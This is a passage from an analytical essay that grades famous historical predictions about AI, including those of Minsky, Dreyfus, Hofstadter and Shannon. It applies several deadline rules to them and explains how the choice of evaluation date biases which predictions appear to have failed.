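| Time words | 1 right, 4 wrong, 3 unresolved | 2 right, 5 wrong, 1 unresolved |
| Context | 4 right, 4 wrong, 0 unresolved | 4 right, 4 wrong, 0 unresolved |
| Lifetime to 80 | 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 unresolved | 2 right, 6 wrong, 0 unresolved |
| Left open | 1 right, 2 wrong, 5 unresolved | 1 right, 2 wrong, 5 unresolved |

The dispute over human-level AI affects only the open rule. A reader who thinks human-level AI arrived in 2026 would change the last count to 4 right, 2 wrong and 2 unresolved. Verdicts under the other three rules would stay the same, because all the deadlines they set for Simon and Minsky had passed by January 2016. A grader who assigns deadlines can therefore grade these claims without deciding whether today's systems count as generally intelligent.

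These counts don't measure the accuracy of AI forecasters, or even of these seven people. The eight claims are famous or useful as examples, and Minsky and Shannon each made two of them. Leaving out Shannon's two would lower the lifetime rule's score in December 2026 from 2 in 8 to 0 in 6.

A larger collection of famous quotations would have a similar fault. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no prediction of how fast the field would reach human-level AI, and suggests that sceptics may have had less motive than optimists to write about it. Even the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' edited version of the MIRI dataset aren't very diverse. About 70% come from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

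### Minsky's generation

As of December 2026, Minsky's 1967 prediction is wrong under every rule that gives it a deadline. The deadline is 1992 if a generation is 25 years and 1997 if it is 30. AGIRecord also uses 30 years and lists the prediction as closed and incorrect. Applying Simon's twenty-year period to Minsky's prediction would give 1987, and the lifetime rule gives 2007.

The grader doesn't need to choose among these dates, because the problem was not substantially solved by any of them. The claim would still be open in December 2026 only if a generation lasted more than 59 years, about twice the usual figure.

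The rules would have given different verdicts at the end of 2000. The deadlines of 1987, 1992 and 1997 had passed, but the lifetime deadline was seven years away, so a grader working then would have had to choose between "wrong" and "unresolved".

Two other statements by Minsky are obvious sources for a context horizon, but neither is reliable. In *Life* magazine, the journalist Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". That would put the deadline no later than 1978, but Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspells the name of the robot it is about and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

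Minsky later said he had shared the "realism" of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Counted from 1967, that range ends in 2367, so the claim would still be open. But Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing the remark before 1981. A range of four centuries also contradicts "within a generation", and Minsky's words in 1967 should take priority over what he remembered later.

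Only the open rule avoids grading the prediction as false, because it treats "within a generation" as if it meant "eventually". A reader who thinks AI was substantially solved in 2026 would grade Minsky as right under the open rule, but as 19 to 39 years late under the deadlines from 1987 to 2007.

### Dreyfus and the chess champion

The verdict on Dreyfus's chess claim depends on how long he meant it to hold. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, 31 years and five months after Dreyfus published his paper. The claim is right if its deadline came before that win, and wrong if the deadline came later or there was none.

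| What the grader assumes | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus meant only to deny Simon's forecast | November 1967 | Right |
| He meant the next ten years | December 1975 | Right |
| He meant his own lifetime, and the grader assumes death at 65 | 1994 | Right |
| He meant his own lifetime, and the grader assumes death at 80 | 2009 | Wrong |
| He meant that digital computers could never do it | None | Wrong |

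Some passages in the paper support a short horizon. Dreyfus opens with Simon's ten-year forecasts and hopes that AI researchers will meet on the forecasts' tenth anniversary to compare them with reality. He later remarks that no program can play even amateur chess, although "the world championship tournament is only two years away". He was right that Simon's forecast would fail.

His argument about what computers can't do, however, applies beyond ten years, because he called the limit a matter of principle. In his account, a strong player notices a promising part of the board without examining every piece, and only then starts to calculate. A digital computer has to calculate from the start, and the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. To reduce that number, the program needs rules for judging positions, such as a definition of "danger". But whether a piece is in danger depends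 on the rest of the position, which the program also has to define. Dreyfus concluded that a program with simple definitions would play crudely, while one designed to take everything into account would loop forever without making a move.

Dreyfus's claim about digital computers is an argument from principle, which sets no deadline, so "never" is the better reading. The grader can grade his two claims separately. He was right that there would be no computer champion by November 1967, but wrong that a champion would need a different kind of computer. The context rule produces "right" in the table because it applies the first claim's deadline to the second.

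Other graders have judged the paper more favorably. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call Dreyfus's work "very prescient". Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the techniques of the time.

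That narrower reading changes the predicted event rather than the deadline, and the chess claim is still wrong under it. Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, which was already the basic method of chess programs in 1965. The narrower reading helps more with translation, which Dreyfus put in the area he considered beyond digital computers altogether. Modern translation programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so their success is compatible with his criticism of 1960s methods.

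### Why the denials looked safe

At the end of 1996, Dreyfus's claim had stood for 31 years and Hofstadter's for 17. Over the same period the optimists had failed repeatedly and in public. Simon's chess forecast expired in 1967, and Dreyfus had already collected several shorter ones:

- Edwin Reifler, who worked on machine translation, expected in 1957 that a device would read a whole page at a glance in about two years.
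- Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who himself collected failed forecasts, reported in 1959 that the best estimates for a reliable print reader were about five years.
- Herbert Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later.

All three dates had passed by the time Dreyfus published, and none of these machines had appeared. A reader comparing the two sides would have seen failures only among the optimists. But only the optimists had given dates by which their predictions could fail. Another year without a computer champion did not count against Dreyfus and Hofstadter, even if they were wrong about what computers could do.

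A false prediction that something will never happen can go unrefuted for decades. If an event has the same chance of happening each year and a median wait of 30 years, the probability that it has still not happened is 79% after ten years and 63% after twenty. The survival of such a prediction is therefore some evidence in its favour, but much weaker evidence than the optimists' failures make it seem.

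A prediction that something will never happen becomes wrong as soon as it happens. David Levy, a chess master who had publicly bet that no program would beat him, is on record predicting both outcomes for computer chess. A columnist in Standpoint recalls believing Levy's claim that no computer would ever be stronger than the best human players. But Levy also told *Omni* magazine that he was "absolutely sure that in due course" a computer would be world champion, in an interview that Afflictor reprinted as *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. Both statements were still unresolved at the end of 1996. Deep Blue's victory in May 1997 settled both in favor of his prediction that a computer would be champion.

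Even this event's date is open to some argument, because Hofstadter wrote about a program that could beat anyone, and one narrow match victory may not prove that. Standpoint calls the 1997 match contentious and treats 2006 as the final defeat, when the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game. If 2006 is the date, Hofstadter's claim would have been unresolved at the end of 2000 under the time-word, lifetime and open rules, and wrong only later. Under the context rule it would still be right.

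In his review, Davis calls Hofstadter's prediction about chess programs "thoroughly disproved", although he was writing after a match that Kasparov had won, when Deep Blue could beat only "almost anyone". A strict grader would have waited before closing the prediction. Davis also argues that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. He thinks a reasoner with that ability is far more creative and adaptable than one without it, whatever happens in later chess matches. That may be true, but the grader should record it as a separate claim.

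Sceptics can avoid this problem by giving a date. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of the year no single AI system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. jessicata marked this correct soon after the year ended, which no grader could have done if Marcus had said "never".

### What a later evaluation date changes

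Under the open rule, waiting longer can only help undated optimistic predictions and hurt undated sceptical ones. The prediction that computers would become world champions "in due course" would still have turned out right if they had done so in 2097 instead of 1997.

In 1961, John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, objected to bets with no deadline. Minsky had just bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could "eventually" read handwriting faster than a person. Muehlhauser reports that Pierce called such bets nice but asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Pierce added that people enjoy talking about things that nobody can prove will not happen. The IBM 704 is no longer in use, but Minsky's bet is still unresolved under the open rule.

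Imputed deadlines reverse the effect for claims that haven't come true. Between the end of 2000 and December 2026, the lifetime rule changes both of Minsky's predictions from unresolved to wrong, and the time-word rule does the same to his claim about "our lifetime". Shannon is the only sceptic whose verdict changes. His "long way in the future" becomes right after 2006. Small differences in the grading date can also matter. On 1 January 2000, a grader would have had to leave Good's forecast open because the twentieth century still had a year to run.

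A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists shows the same shift without relying on famous quotations. It asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. At the end of 2000, a grader could have marked the 27% wrong and nobody right. The 50 years ended in 2022, before most people would say that machines had reached that level, so by 2026 the 32% were wrong too and the 42% were right. In 2000 the survey would have looked like more evidence that AI experts are too optimistic, although the largest group later turned out to be right.

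The evaluation date also affects what failed predictions seem to have in common. The failed predictions in the MIRI dataset had a similar spread of horizons to the whole set, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that current predictions were likely to be just as wrong. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that predictions that have already failed are disproportionately early ones with short horizons.

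Suppose three people predict an event at the end of 1980, three more at the end of 1990 and three more at the end of 2000. Each time, one says the event is 10 years away, one says 20 and one says 30, and it never happens.

| Evaluation date | Predictions that have failed | Their average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 3 of 9 | 13.3 years |
| End of 2010 | 6 of 9 | 16.7 years |
| End of 2020 | 8 of 9 | 18.8 years |
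| End of 2030 | 9 of 9 | 20 years |

Even if forecasters chose the same range of horizons in every decade, someone who studied the failures in 2000 would conclude that bad predictions have short horizons, because fewer of the long-horizon predictions would have come due. So if the failures in a real dataset have the same range of horizons as the whole set, the earlier and later predictions probably had different horizons to begin with. AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them similar, apart from the earliest. All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons below the dataset's median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is 1 in 64.
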